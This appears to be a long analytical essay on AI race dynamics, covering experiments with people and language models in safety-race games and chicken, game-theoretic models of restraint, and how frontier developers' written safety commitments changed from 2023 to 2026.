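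The rival's previous move mattered more. In the simpler regressions, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.4, enough to raise a 50% chance of playing unsafe to about 70%. The planned analysis, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless overall, gave an estimate less than half as large and only borderline significant (p = 0.057). People who opened with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to play unsafe later.

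The finding in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind multiplied their odds of going unsafe by about 1.3. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, the relationship reversed, and players who were ahead tended to be unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. The experiment gives fair support to the idea that people match a reckless rival, but little to the idea that falling behind makes them reckless.

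The experiment can't show whether long races are safer, because every group played under the same ending rule. The prize was worth about 11 units a round, compared with a benefit of 4 for the players to share, so this was a fairly short race in the original model's terms.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. They compared the first five rounds with those of the human players.

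| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

The models played quite differently from one another, which these averages don't show. GPT-5-nano made between 12% and 15% unsafe moves at every cap on risk, while Gemini 3 Flash went from 100% at the lowest cap to 54% at the highest. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in essentially every move at the 10% cap and in almost none at 90%, so its average of 33% doesn't match how it played in any race. Its switch fits the payoffs, since players earn more at the lowest cap if both are unsafe, and more at the other caps if both are safe. People showed no such switch, but the evolutionary model also predicts a sharp one, between the two higher caps, with 99%, 98% and 2% unsafe moves from the lowest cap to the highest.

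People also differed much more from one another. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the human players, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. GPT-5.4-nano came within two points of the human average, but its rival's last move was a poor predictor of its next move, whereas for people it was the best predictor. A simulation that uses one language model in place of many executives would therefore probably miss much of the variety in their behavior, even if it got the average right.

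Instructions telling a model that its executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and correctly worked out expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The larger models may well do better, but nobody gave them the same test.

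Races with three, four and five players used only the two smallest OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither showed the steady rise in unsafe play that would be expected from Han and colleagues' model. However, the payoffs also changed with the number of players. The players still shared a benefit of 4, so each player's payoff from an all-safe round fell from 0.33 with three players to 0 with four and −0.2 with five.

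GPT-5-nano became more reckless as it fell behind, making unsafe moves 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. Under instructions that favoured risk, the leaders made unsafe moves more often than the players behind them. Pham and colleagues suspect that this is because making unsafe moves had put those players in the lead. This reverse causation also affects the human results on falling behind.

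### Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma in stories

The race game can't produce chicken, so the better evidence on how language models play chicken comes from *GT-HarmBench*. Its 379 chicken scenarios and 490 prisoner's dilemmas are short stories about subjects such as autonomous weapons. In the main test, each of 15 models played against itself. The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 77% of the chicken scenarios but only 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas. Theory predicts a gap in this direction, because only in chicken does each player do worst when neither holds back. The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat, because in many chicken scenarios the total payoff is the same whether one side holds back or both do.

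Individual models differed far more than the averages did. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98% in the prisoner's dilemma and 92% in chicken, Gemini 3 Flash scored 18% and 91%, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2% and 54%. All three predate the frontier models of late 2026. Given only the payoffs, without the story, most models chose the selfish move in the prisoner's dilemma, and the average rate of equilibrium play rose to 91%. Some of the restraint in the main results was therefore a response to the story rather than the incentives.

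The most interesting result for developers is that promises can make crashes more common. In a test on six models, letting the players exchange messages before a game of chicken raised the share of mutual crashes from 6% to 26%, and binding contracts raised it to 38%. A model that had been told its opponent would swerve often drove straight on, and the two crashed when both did this. As in the theory, a commitment to caution encouraged the other side to race. However, the contracts were only paragraphs added to a prompt, and a real contract that bound both sides would have prevented the crashes.

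### From players to companies

Games like these are good for isolating a mechanism. If two strangers with nothing against each other drift into matching each other's unsafe moves, then a race doesn't need unusually greedy or reckless people. The games are much less useful for estimating how often a company would cut corners on safety. The worst setback in the human experiment cost a player about £2.40, and the whole session took around 20 minutes. The players also had no investors, board, staff or regulators to answer to. Some of these would push a chief executive towards speed and others towards caution, so it isn't clear whether real companies would cut corners more or less often than the players did.

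A more basic limitation is that the risk was private. A setback struck only a winner, so a player who held back faced no risk. The experiment therefore leaves out the shared hazard central to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In a supplement to their model, Han and colleagues let an unsafe player's disaster destroy a safe opponent's earnings too. In a short race this changes nothing, because a safe player who has lost the prize has little left to lose. In a long race it makes safety harder to sustain, because playing safe no longer protects a player's earnings. The risk above which unconditional safety beats unsafe play rises from 64% to 74%.

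Role-play can include some of what the two-button game leaves out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play technology companies and the American and Chinese governments. Teams could negotiate, spy and keep research secret, and an unsafe system could lead to a bad outcome for everyone. When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. The companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Some signed agreements to stop advancing AI until the safety research was complete, then continued in secret.

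That is closer to the worry about real oversight commitments than pressing "safe" or "unsafe" is. But the evidence comes from the recollections of three facilitators who had helped design the game, with written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most of the players already knew a lot about AI risk and may have acted out the race they expected to see.

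## Why a promise of restraint weakens under competition

The companies in the role-play sessions signed agreements to stop and then carried on in secret. A real developer seldom needs to do this, because it can usually rewrite a promise it wrote itself. It will be most tempted to do so when keeping the promise would require it to hold back.

A developer might promise to pause if one of its models could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. When it makes the promise, its best model is nowhere near that ability, so the developer gives up almost nothing. It also benefits immediately, because some customers and officials trust it more and some researchers choose to work there. Two years later, a new model is close to the threshold and a rival's best model is equally capable. A three-month pause would now mean losing sales that quarter and perhaps falling behind the rival. The pause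 would reduce the chance of a catastrophe, but everyone else would share that benefit, including the rival.

A small change to the running example shows how large the temptation to break a promise of restraint can be. Suppose the risk of catastrophe when both developers race is 8% instead of 15%, with everything else unchanged. A mutual race is then worth −8 to each developer, while yielding alone is still worth −11.8. Compared with a mutual race, a developer that keeps its promise while its rival races loses 3.8 points and its rival gains 15.8. Its restraint therefore raises their combined payoff by 12 points, but all of the benefit goes to the rival.

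An honest company might still have good reason to make the promise. Suppose the goodwill is worth 1 point, and the company sees a one-in-four chance that it will ever have to pause while a level rival races. The expected loss is 0.95 points, so the promise is just worth making. If the company does have to pause, it already has most of the goodwill and faces the full loss of 3.8 points. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because the company has reason to make it in advance but no longer has reason to carry it out when the time comes. A company that means to rewrite its promise later has even more reason to make one, since it gets the goodwill without expecting to bear the loss. Outsiders therefore can't learn much from the promise alone about whether a company intends to keep it.

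A promise that a developer can rewrite doesn't bind it at this point, because the promise barely changes the payoffs. Openly breaking the promise would damage the developer's reputation, but amending it first does less damage because the developer can then truthfully say that it is following its policy. If the joint risk were 15%, as in the game of chicken, the promise would also add little, because the developer would already do best to yield to a determined rival.

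Tan describes safety testing as an "alignment tax" on speed, and argues that those who see no limit to what they would lose by coming second will rationally remove safeguards to go faster. Most companies would lose only a limited amount, so they should be willing to accept some delay for testing. But they will probably accept less delay when a rival catches up.

### How a promise weakens without anyone breaking it

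Suppose the developer has tied its promise to a test. People with some biology training attempt a difficult laboratory task, half of them with the model's help. If those with help succeed at least twice as often as those without it, the developer will withhold the model.

The company can move the threshold. A month before the trial, it changes the wording from "some biology training" to "no scientific training", arguing that biologists could find the information elsewhere. The new model helps biologists a great deal and novices very little, so it now falls below the threshold.

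Even if the company keeps its threshold, it can interpret the result leniently. Suppose 8 of 20 people succeed with the model and 4 of 20 succeed without it. The success rate has doubled, but in such small groups the difference could easily be due to chance. A more cautious company would run a bigger trial, but this one reports that it found no statistically significant effect and releases the model.

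Larger tests take time, and a company in a hurry may shorten even a test it had already planned. Suppose it had given specialists six weeks to find everything the model could do, and a rival then announces a launch in two weeks. The company cuts the test to nine days and uses ordinary prompts. The model then looks weaker than it is, though nobody has falsified anything. Short tests are also more likely to be inconclusive, which makes it easier to interpret the results leniently.

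Publishing the safety report late delays criticism until it can have little effect. The company has promised a report with every release, but this one appears seven weeks after the model, when thousands of businesses have already built products on it. Outside experts notice the shortened test at once, but by then withdrawing the model would be far more expensive than delaying it would have been.

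A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards because of what rivals do, so its duty to keep them depends on those rivals. Suppose developers A and B may each drop a safeguard once somebody else releases a similar model without it. Neither may go first, so the clauses do no harm until a third developer, C, releases such a model. A and B are then free to follow, and their standards can fall to those of the least careful company without either breaking its own policy. If the clauses also apply when a rival is about to release such a model, a rumour might be enough to let A and B drop the safeguard.

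The company can also keep the policy's test and threshold but change who applies them. At first, a safety committee can stop a release. After a reorganisation, the committee only gives advice, and a product council whose members' bonuses depend on launch dates makes the decision. The people judging the same evidence will now lose money if they accept that it justifies a delay.

A dangerous model stays off the market only if the company sets the threshold in the right place, the test detects the ability, the company reads the result honestly, and someone with authority acts on it. If each step works nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four work only about two times in three. A company can therefore weaken its promise considerably through changes that each look minor.

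Any of these changes could be an honest improvement. Developers often write thresholds before anyone has seen the models they will apply to, and some tests do waste weeks. A single amendment is therefore weak evidence of competitive pressure, but a series is more informative. If a company were only learning from experience, some of its revisions would make release harder, and the revisions as a whole wouldn't cluster around rivals' launches. Outsiders can find a new threshold or competitor clause by comparing versions of a policy, but they may be unable to detect a lenient reading or a shortened test.

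### How rivals respond when one developer slows down

If a developer keeps its promise, the effect on the race depends largely on how its rivals respond, and the models seem to give contradictory predictions. In chicken, a credible promise to yield encourages the rival to race, since racing against a cautious opponent has a payoff of 7.8, compared with 0 for holding back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the opposite. According to a summary of their result by UChicago Harris (2026), if one company convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. The paper's abstract makes the more guarded claim that commitment devices can improve welfare "in some environments".

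The two results differ because one developer's restraint gives a rival reasons both to speed up and to slow down. It makes the race less dangerous, so the rival has less to fear from going fast, but it also makes the rival less likely to lose, so the rival has less need to go fast. In chicken, only fear of a crash holds a driver back, so removing that fear leads to more racing. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm gains less from speed when a competitor slows down, so it can move some resources back to safety. The firm can also make a small adjustment, while a driver can only swerve or go straight on.

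*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* shows that rivals can respond in either direction even when fear of a crash doesn't come into it. When one lab slows slightly, each of its rivals becomes more likely to win the prize. A rival then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But if there are three or more equal labs, its chance of winning also moves closer to one half, where a head start changes the odds most, and that is a reason to speed up. Near the point where all the labs are equal, rivals slow down if

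prize / other stake > N(N − 2)

where N is the number of labs and the other stake is what each lab expects to be worth without the prize, provided there is no catastrophe. If the ratio is smaller, rivals speed up. The right-hand side is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four. With two labs, any prize at all is enough to make the rival slow down, in agreement with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. With four, the prize must be worth more than eight times the other stake. A small act of restraint is therefore more likely to backfire in a crowded field.

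Gan assumes three labs and a prize worth exactly three times the other stake. Under these assumptions, rivals don't respond if one lab restrains itself very slightly, but they slow down if it restrains itself more. The table compares restraint by one lab with a common rule that holds all three to the same research share, meaning the share of computing power each puts into capability research. Without either, each lab's research share is 50% and the risk of catastrophe is 75%.

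| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk with one lab restrained | Risk under a common rule | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the reduction in risk in the first row comes from the restrained lab's own caution. Under the model's formulas, the risk would have fallen to 61% even if the rivals had stayed at 50%, so their response accounts for only about 4 of the 18 percentage points. The figures depend on Gan's illustrative calibration, but they show that most of the risk can remain even when rivals respond in the right direction.

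A voluntary promise by all three labs to adopt the common pace wouldn't hold in this model either. At that pace, another month of delay reduces the danger by far less than a racing lab would require to accept the delay, so each lab would gain by speeding up again.

The value of slowing down also depends on what a rival does later. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader at the safety threshold can race at once or slow down until the follower catches up. Racing is worth 0.345 per unit of the leader's initial profit rate. If the leader slows down and the follower keeps racing after catching up, the leader gets 0.340. If the follower also keeps to the pace of safety research, their formulas give the leader about 0.370. With these numbers, the leader should slow down if it thinks the follower is at least 17% likely to reciprocate. Fudenberg and Koh chose the numbers to illustrate the point,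 so the 17% isn't a guide for any actual company. But a developer may have good reason to try restraint even when it doubts its rival will follow, as long as it would lose little if the rival kept racing.

### What makes a promise hold

A penalty deters racing only if it is larger than the gain from breaking the promise. In the example with a joint risk of 8%, a developer gains 3.8 by racing if its rival races and 7.8 if its rival holds back. A penalty above 7.8 would make restraint the better choice in both cases. If inspectors catch only half the breaches, the penalty must exceed 15.6. Better inspection can therefore make up for a smaller penalty, and a larger penalty can partly make up for weaker inspection.

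Verification is the easiest of these measures for a developer to begin alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who check whether a company is keeping its commitments. He called this the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable. He left limits on the speed of AI progress to later steps that need coordination between companies or governments. That division makes sense under competition, because a developer loses much less ground by admitting evaluators than by slowing down.

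A developer can escape a promise most easily by rewriting it, so someone outside the company should also have a say over amendments. If a policy change took effect only after six months, or needed an auditor's approval, a developer alarmed by a rival's launch next month couldn't use an amendment to release the model it has just tested. Without such a limit, even a sincere promise depends on the developer's own judgment. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but Anthropic alone decides whether its belief has changed.

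In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. This conflict of interest would exist even if Amodei's concern were genuine.

Developers can also make their restraint conditional on each other's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep to the pace of safety research indefinitely if each threatens to race forever once the other departs from it. This works whenever both firms value pacing at least as much as racing, provided the danger isn't so great that the threat is no longer credible. In practice, racing forever seems too harsh, because a single false alarm would end all restraint. A developer could instead suspend its restraint until inspectors had checked for a violation, though that would punish brief cheating less.

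Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, combine conditional promises with penalties. Before the short race described earlier, two players can agree to play safe, and the agreement stands only if both sign. The population contains five kinds of player:

- Some sign, play safe and punish a partner that cheats.
- Some sign and play safe but leave the punishing to others.
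- Some sign and then cheat.
- Some refuse to sign and play unsafe.
- Some refuse to sign but play safe anyway.

Nobody punishes a player for refusing to sign, but a player who refuses can't gain an advantage by racing while the first two kinds of player are careful, because they are careful only with a partner that has signed. A one-sided promise lets the other player gain that advantage.

Agreements help most when the risk is between 33% and 78%, where unsafe play would otherwise take over and leave everyone worse off. Players who sign and punish do best in the lower part of this range, and those who are safe without signing do best in the upper part. Below 33%, where unsafe play gives everyone a higher payoff, most players play unsafe and refuse to sign. Punishing every unsafe player would also suppress some of this low-risk racing, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. That judgment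 is based only on the players' payoffs, and leaving those who refuse to sign unpunished would look worse if their accidents could harm everyone.

Punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If it also slows the punisher from 1 to 0.7, the punisher is still faster. If it stops the punisher completely, the cheat can pull ahead, and Han and colleagues find that cheats may then survive. An institution outside the race can impose the penalty without falling behind. Their results with such an institution are similar, though a smaller penalty reduces unsafe play less where the dilemma exists.

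This is fair support for enforcement by someone outside the race. It is weaker support for developers' voluntary promises, because a promise in the model is much simpler. A player agrees to be safe in every round, and its partner can see whether it was. Unlike a developer, the player has no threshold it could move or test it could shorten.

### When the rival is less careful

The best defence of flexible promises is that a developer that stops alone may leave the lead to a less careful one. A rigid promise would then take the more careful company out of the race just when its safety work mattered most. Amodei argues that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. He also believes that a successful, careful company can start a "race to the top", in which others copy its safety practices. In his November essay, he says he asks new recruits to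 tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

A developer has a sound case for staying in the race if its rival would be more dangerous alone than the two are together. In the game of chicken, a mutual race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, so stopping makes a catastrophe less likely as long as the rival's risk alone is below 15%. But the developer also cares about winning, and staying in gives it a higher payoff once the rival's risk alone passes about 5.6%. Between those two figures, it would refuse to stop even though stopping would make everyone safer. It might sincerely blame the rival's carelessness, when much of its reason was that it didn't want to lose. Someone who also fears what an authoritarian winner would do with AI could reasonably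 want the developer to stay in even if the rival's risk alone is below 15%.

Each developer can think of itself as the careful one, so if all of them write an exception for less careful rivals into their promises, all of them may use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic induces others to do both. He considers this a poor bargain because the safety standards at Anthropic's "top" are, in his view, still woefully inadequate. He also argues that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz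 agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

The danger from a less careful rival justifies an exception to the promise, but that doesn't mean the developer should decide when the exception applies. A policy could let a developer continue past its threshold only after an outside evaluator had confirmed that a particular rival had a comparable model and weaker safeguards. The evaluator would also have to judge whether staying in the race was likely to reduce the danger, which is a much harder question. A developer that was merely afraid of losing would then have to keep its promise.

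## How written safety commitments changed from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary promises to the White House. They said they would guard the weights of unreleased models, share what they learned about dangers, and test their models for security risks before release, partly with outside experts. None of them committed to a particular response if a test went badly.

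Safety frameworks filled that gap. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which it called "a living document" (OpenAI, 2023). At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep it below them. Taken literally, this pledge was as strong as anything in the frameworks, but each company chose its own thresholds, so the pledge could be no stricter than the framework a company wrote to carry it out. As companies revised their frameworks, they mostly promised more reporting and weakened their commitments to stop development or deployment.

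### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first RSP sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model with more dangerous abilities needed a higher level, with tighter security and stronger limits on use. PC Gamer quotes the original text, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. The promise covered training as well as release, and it remained, in different words, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

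Anthropic's commitment was never quite unconditional. From October 2024, a footnote allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk. If it lowered them, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

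The October 2024 revision also loosened the testing schedule. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that in the policy's first year, one round of tests finished three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic extended the interval to six months, explaining that the short deadline had favoured frequent tests over good ones. That explanation is plausible, though a three-day overrun is a weak reason to double the interval. The revision also added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development.

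In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, a level it first put into effect that month. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it had to protect against. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It argued that people who wanted help with weapons would be more likely to trick a public model than steal one, and that few employees could manage a theft. That argument may well be right, but a company under competitive pressure would also make such a change at this point, just as complying with the standard was becoming a burden.

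### The February 2026 rewrite

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to another threshold. On 10 February, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, its threshold for the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) divides safeguards into two columns: those Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Its earlier promise to keep risk acceptable or else stop is now among the industry recommendations.

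Anthropic's own plans can differ greatly from its recommendations for the industry. For AI that helps a well-equipped team develop new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even such a team couldn't reliably trick the model or steal it, which would probably require security near SL4, a demanding level on RAND's security scale. Anthropic therefore tells readers that its own plan may fall short of what it thinks safety requires.

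Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Firstpost reports that in a statement to Business Insider, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

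Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given the competition, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) quotes him as saying that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival labs kept advancing.

Kaplan's remark that a lone pause would help nobody is too strong as a general claim about races. In both the game of chicken and Gan's model of three labs, one developer's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely even if its rivals keep going. The remark would hold only if the remaining developers were about as dangerous without Anthropic as with it. That could be true, particularly if a careful company's safety research protects everyone, but it depends on the particular rivals.

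### When Anthropic would still delay

Version 3.0 also sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations, depending on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
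- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if it must.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

In terms of the simple games, Anthropic had promised to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. It now promises to hold back if they do, or if it is so far ahead that it would lose little by waiting. A sensible player who expects a stag hunt would make the same conditional promise. In the evolutionary race models, conditional safety also spreads in situations where unconditional safety fails.

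Anthropic has to know a lot about its competitors before the duty to delay applies. The duty doesn't apply if even one competitor at the frontier is careless, or if Anthropic lacks evidence about one. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of being able to show that their model is safe, all four could do so only 41% of the time. Because several developers are close together and most of their best models are private, Anthropic will probably spend most of its time outside both situations that require a delay.

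If Anthropic goes ahead partly because its rivals are dangerous anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to encourage regulation. When this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must both approve the risk report. These requirements make the exception harder to use, but nobody outside Anthropic's own governance can refuse it.

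### What Anthropic added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added two requirements. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering its models, their safeguards and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals, and grade its own progress toward them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers both released and unreleased models and lists changes to the RSP since the previous report. One goal in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap was to build an internal method of finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons safeguards that was as effective as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records this goal as complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months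 early. Companies can evidently meet goals that carry no penalties, at least when the work doesn't require them to slow down.

Anthropic's duty to obtain outside review is limited. It applies only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge the conclusions. In February, none of its models required a review, although the company was running pilots. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements. They have 30 days to comment after receiving the report, but the company can act without waiting for their comments.

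Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July. The April changes strengthened it by giving the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also stated explicitly that it could pause in situations the policy didn't cover. In a smaller change, "separate internal reviewers" no longer had to criticise each Risk Report, and the company would instead "solicit comprehensive internal feedback".

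In May, Anthropic made its threshold for new biological weapons easier to cross in one respect and harder in another. Under version 3.0, a model crossed it by significantly helping a team of experts make a weapon far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Under the new wording, the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to stand in for one of the few hundred specialists who could otherwise design it. Anthropic said the new wording fitted the threat better.

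The threshold for automated AI research changed more. In February, a model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold is met if either models can replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress as a whole has doubled or is expected to, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to increase further.

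Suppose the effective scale of AI training has been growing ninefold a year. Growth in computing power then slows, which would cut that figure to threefold without AI assistants, but the assistants bring it back up to ninefold. By Anthropic's measure, which counts 81-fold growth as twice the pace of ninefold, the assistants have doubled the pace of research. They still wouldn't meet the second test, because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic defends this by arguing that the slowdown and the assistants' contribution could keep offsetting each other, so there would be no reason to expect a runaway acceleration.

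That is reasonable if the threshold is meant to mark the start of such a runaway. But the same definition of "highly capable" also determines when Anthropic must get an outside review and when its duties to delay apply. A threshold that is harder to reach postpones these requirements, and the danger from automated research might already be considerable by the time they take effect.

Version 3.4 made smaller changes to the reporting rules. Anthropic must now disclose that it has made redactions and usually explain why. But it needs to share the full report with at least 200 employees, rather than all staff with regular clearance, and a report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier.

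### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI made its main revision in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) concentrates on three areas of dangerous capability, the first of which is biology and chemistry. In announcing it, OpenAI included a competitor clause: if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. Before doing so, it must

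- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

These conditions are stricter than the clause in the earlier example of developers A, B and C. A rumour of a rival's launch isn't enough to meet them, and OpenAI can't relax its safeguards in secret. The third condition is the least reassuring because once a rival has released a dangerous model to everybody, one more may add little to the overall risk. The condition is therefore easiest to meet when the overall risk is already highest. Under the last condition, OpenAI's safeguards must remain stronger than those of its least careful rival, but they can be only slightly stronger. OpenAI also decides for itself whether all four conditions hold.

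OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments start from opposite defaults. OpenAI keeps its requirement until a careless rival gives it a reason to reduce it, while Anthropic has no duty to meet the industry-wide standard until it knows that its rivals are careful or far behind. As written, OpenAI's commitment is more demanding when neither company knows what its rivals are doing.

The 2025 revision also made it voluntary, rather than mandatory, for OpenAI to test whether its models could spread disinformation (Fortune, 2025). The first version had a category for persuasion, whose top level was a model able to talk almost anyone into acting on a belief. OpenAI said it removed the category because such risks didn't fit its new definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that persuasion partly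 needs a response from society but didn't think this excused OpenAI. While cutting back this testing, the company also added Safeguards Reports, which explain how it designs strong safeguards and checks that they work.

Version 2 also required OpenAI to halt development of a model at the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given, and said that the rating required stronger safeguards.

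OpenAI was therefore revising its rules when a model that had to meet them was nearly ready. A developer is most tempted to set a low standard at that point, but that is also when it first knows what the standard needs to cover.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's framework also linked some safeguards to what rivals did. In the February 2025 version, the company described certain mitigations as recommendations for the industry as a whole, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them. It said its own adoption might depend on whether others followed. Anthropic's second column, introduced a year later, is based on much the same reasoning. In September 2025, Google DeepMind strengthened its framework in another way, by adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

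Meta's February 2025 framework also makes its commitments depend on rivals, though less explicitly. Its most serious thresholds apply to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor's model already enables the same attack, Meta's model no longer meets that condition, so a rival's carelessness could reduce Meta's obligations even without a clause about competitors.

xAI set a numerical limit in its framework of August 2025. It would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than one in twenty restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons. Outsiders can understand such a limit more easily than a "strong argument", but xAI chooses the queries, and an easy set would make the limit simple to meet.

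The table sets out the main changes at the three companies with a clear sequence of versions.

| Company | Date | Earlier duty | Later duty | Stated reason | Stronger or weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Full tests every three months | Full tests every six months | Short deadlines produced worse tests | Weaker |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | No threshold for advancing AI research | Threshold added | Early warning of very rapid progress | Stronger |
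| Anthropic | May 2025 | ASL-3 security covers most insiders | Sophisticated insiders excluded | Theft by insiders adds little risk | Weaker |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Don't train or deploy without adequate safeguards | Delay if clearly ahead, or if all close rivals are demonstrably careful | Collective action problem | Weaker |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Reports on particular models and safeguards | Risk Report every three to six months | Transparency and accountability | Stronger |
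| Anthropic | April 2026 | Trust consulted on outside reviewers | Trust can request a review and must approve reviewers | None given | Stronger |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Highly capable if a model could double the 2018–2024 pace | Models must replace all researchers, or overall progress must double | Earlier wording hard to apply | Probably weaker |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Test for dangerous persuasion | No longer a tracked category | Outside the definition of severe harm | Weaker |
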